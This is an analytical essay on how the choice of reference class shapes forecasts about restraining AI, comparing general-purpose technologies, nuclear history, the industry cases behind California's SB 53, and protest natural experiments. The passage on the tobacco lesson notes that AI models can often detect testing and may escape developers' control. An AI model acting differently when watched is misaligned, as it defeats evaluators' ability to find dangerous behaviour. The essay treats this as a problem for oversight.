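Natural experiments on catastrophic risk policy are rare, so people usually forecast from what happened to similar technologies. The set of technologies they choose is called the reference class, and much of the disagreement about whether anyone can restrain AI comes from using different reference classes.

Mustafa Suleyman, who thinks nobody can hold AI back, bases his argument on the history of general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. As Harrison presents the argument, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all three eventually gave way. Suleyman also thinks modern restrictions are weak, since countries routinely violate the bans on chemical weapons. He sees nuclear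 weapons as a possible exception, partly because they are so hard to build.

Harrison points out that the same examples look much better to someone who wants a delay. Gutenberg was printing books in the 1450s, so if Suleyman's date is right, the Ottomans held out against printing for more than 250 years. A campaigner who wanted ten years to make AI safer would welcome a delay that long. But the delay affected only one empire, and a country that paused its own AI development would still be exposed to dangerous systems built elsewhere.

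Harrison also thinks that who develops a technology, and why, matters more than how widely people can use it, so nuclear power is a closer match for AI than electricity is. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its reactors, which was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, but the government reversed the decision after Fukushima.

A reader, Mikhail Samin, objected that AI differs from all of these cases. He argued that none of the earlier industries could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that policymakers saw none of them as uniquely important for national competitiveness. He thought AI was more like the railways. Samin wanted campaigners to point politicians to a scientific consensus about the danger, and warned that copying the protests against GM crops or nuclear power could do more harm than good.

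Harrison replied that what an industry could spend on lobbying differs from what it does spend, and that the biotechnology and energy industries had spent sums comparable to those for AI. Samin answered that spending on technology lobbying in the US had reached $957 million in 2023, though only part of it concerned AI. Harrison also noted that Reagan's advisers had opposed arms control on national security grounds, but accepted that AI might matter more strategically than the earlier technologies.

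In 2023 Harrison argued that AI companies had far less money than the oil majors, putting OpenAI's value at around $30 billion and Anthropic's at about $5 billion. Both are now worth many times those amounts, which strengthens Samin's position relative to Harrison's.

Another reader, Michael Dello, pointed out that people were already using most of these technologies when governments restricted them. For AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, restrictions might come too late if governments wait until people are using it. Dello thought geoengineering was the best match, since opponents stopped the main experiments before they took place. Harrison agreed about the timing but thought GM crops might be a better match overall, because profits were strong and there had been no earlier disaster.

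Each choice leads to a different forecast:

| Reference class | Reason for choosing it | What its record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | AI could affect the whole economy | They spread eventually, sometimes after long local delays |
| Profitable technologies controlled by large companies | Rich companies build AI | Some governments restrict them while others carry on |
| Technologies that states consider vital to their security | The United States and China are competing over AI | States often build them first and agree on limits later, though Sweden gave up its weapons programme |
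| Technologies stopped before use | A first mistake with AI could be disastrous | Opponents can stop small projects early |

A class that resembles AI more closely will usually contain fewer cases. Suppose a researcher had complete lists of the first two kinds of technology, and of those that were both under the control of large companies and vital to rival states. These counts are invented:

| Class | Cases | Restricted within ten years | Rate | Plausible range (95%) |
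|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0–17% |
| Large companies | 12 | 4 | 33% | 10–65% |
| Large companies and rival states | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1–72% |

The last class fits AI best, but it has only five cases, so it rules out very little. Someone trying to discourage a campaign could cite the first row, while its organisers could cite the second. A researcher can limit this freedom to pick a convenient class by choosing the criteria before looking up what happened to each technology, and by reporting the forecast for every reasonable class.

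### Nuclear history

Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the wider web for works in English, then followed up the reference lists. Each work had to focus on the risks or governance of AI, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations.

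The authors of these works draw on very different parts of nuclear history:

| Part of nuclear history | Lesson that some authors draw for AI |
|---|---|
| 1938–45, from the discovery of fission to the first bomb test | Secrets leak, so don't leave safety work until the last moment |
| 1944–51, plans for international control of atomic energy | Radical proposals can briefly get a serious hearing, but rivals reject plans that preserve one country's lead |
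| Cold War deterrence | The threat of sabotage might discourage a race to build superintelligence |
| The Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections | Governments could control advanced chips as they control nuclear material |
| Safety rules for nuclear power | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

Early studies often focused on the 1940s, when people were trying to control a weapon that did not yet exist or had only just appeared. More recent studies tend to use later treaties, inspections and regulation. Hatz thinks this change reflects AI's rapid development, and warns that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can finish their studies.

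A forecast about AI policy based on nuclear history can reverse depending on which period is used. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Someone who compares AI today with that period would expect a plan for international control to fail, while someone who compares it with 1968 could point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries eventually joined.

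Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is among the 43, explain the difference by arguing that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If they are right, whether the United States and China now share an interest in restraint matters more than which year AI resembles.

Critics of the nuclear comparison say that AI is software and therefore hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has united opinion about the danger. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still be useful because it provides concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings about what won't work, and because it makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

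Campaigners can borrow concepts and bold proposals from a case that has little in common with their own risk, but a warning requires closer similarity. If the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan would have preserved America's nuclear lead, the failure is a warning about AI only if a rival today would see a similar plan the same way. Campaigners have to check whether the cause of a failure is still present, just as they would for a success.

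Hatz concludes that the comparison with nuclear history is clearly valuable to scholars. He was likely to reach that conclusion because the review included only works that made recommendations, so a work that found no lesson in nuclear history, and therefore recommended nothing, would have been left out. The review is a good guide to how researchers use nuclear history, but it can't show how often their advice is right, because few governments have tried the proposals.

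### California's three industries

The expert report that preceded SB 53 drew on several industries. Bommasani and colleagues used three main cases:

- **The internet:** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student released a program to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of them. Many of the weaknesses remained as the network grew. The authors conclude that safety should be part of the early design.
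- **Tobacco:** Companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they publicly stressed doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one line of warning on each packet. The authors conclude that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks.
- **Energy:** ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. The authors conclude that outsiders should check companies' claims.

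Bommasani and colleagues chose their three cases by looking for moments when regulation could have changed what happened. In all three, the early warnings proved right and governments did too little. Bommasani and colleagues also mention pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as regulation that worked. Early fears did not prove exaggerated in any of these six examples. Fears about GM crops were exaggerated, if the European Commission is right that the crops are safe. The six examples show that waiting can do great harm, but not how often acting early is a mistake.

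The authors write that no two cases of technological change are entirely alike, and that they aren't suggesting AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They also note that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release than the internet's designers had. Even so, they think the case for acting early applies equally to AI.

That last difference deserves more weight because it may mean the lesson applies to some AI models and not to others. A company that can withdraw a faulty model can correct an early mistake more easily than engineers could redesign the internet, so waiting for better evidence is less risky. But if anyone can download the model and keep a copy, withdrawing it won't remove those copies, and the comparison with the internet becomes stronger.

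The tobacco lesson also carries over only in part. Disclosure would have helped smokers because the companies already knew about the harm. AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they may not know whether a model could escape their control, and a disclosure law can't reveal a danger they haven't found. Bommasani and colleagues note that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so tests might miss dangerous behaviour.

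These cases are mainly about what a law should contain. A campaigner can learn little from them about whether a march or a private meeting is more likely to get it passed.

### Checking the conditions

Instead of asking whether AI is like tobacco or the bomb, a campaigner can break the comparison into three tasks:

1. Name the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the route produced the result.
2. List the conditions that each step needed.
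3. Check whether each condition holds in the new case.

Suppose someone wants to use Tea Party-style rallies to win a federal law that would require approval before a company releases an advanced AI model. According to Madestam and colleagues, the mechanism was that rallies helped to create local groups, the groups brought out voters, and representatives responded. The conditions might be these:

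| Possible condition | Tea Party | AI campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Large rallies in many places | More than 500 on one day | Hard to meet, since Elmore says it is very hard to get people to attend |
| A party that gains from the extra votes | The Republicans | Unclear, since AI safety has supporters in both parties |
| An election soon enough to use the momentum | A year and a half later | Nearly two years away, since Americans last elected a Congress in November 2026 and will next do so in November 2028 |
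| Representatives can respond with ordinary votes | They could vote more conservatively on bills already before them | A suitable bill would have to reach a vote |

One case can't show which of these conditions were necessary, but the other natural experiments help. The Women's March raised the vote for female candidates in both parties, so protesters may not need to favour a single party. The weather on Earth Day in 1970 still predicted people's views on environmental spending in surveys that began seven years later. A change in opinion may therefore last well beyond the next election, although the Earth Day study did not measure votes.

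The size and spread of the protests are harder to assess. Dickens points out that all of the natural experiments concern large, nationwide protests in the United States, and that causes with so many supporters can't have been far outside what people already considered acceptable. We therefore can't tell from these studies whether small protests for an unfamiliar demand would have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect. Dickens's statistical model gives almost no chance that a new protest would backfire, because his main estimate uses only two studies and both found that protest helped. He warns readers not to take that figure too seriously.

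A campaigner can turn the checklist into a rough forecast. Suppose the rallies would raise the law's chance of passing by 15 percentage points if all the necessary conditions held, and by 1 point otherwise. If there is a 40 percent chance that the conditions hold, the expected effect is 6.6 points (0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 1). The campaign might still be worth paying for, but 6.6 points is less than half of the 15 someone would predict by assuming that AI rallies would work as well as the Tea Party's.

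When an important condition is missing, it may be better to look for a different mechanism than to copy the original campaign on a smaller scale. The open letter against SCoPEx needed no mass movement. It targeted a university, and Harrison thinks universities are more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have already invested heavily in a project. A group with forty supporters probably can't organise 500 rallies, but it might find an institution that would lose as little by cancelling a risky AI project as Harvard would by cancelling a test flight.
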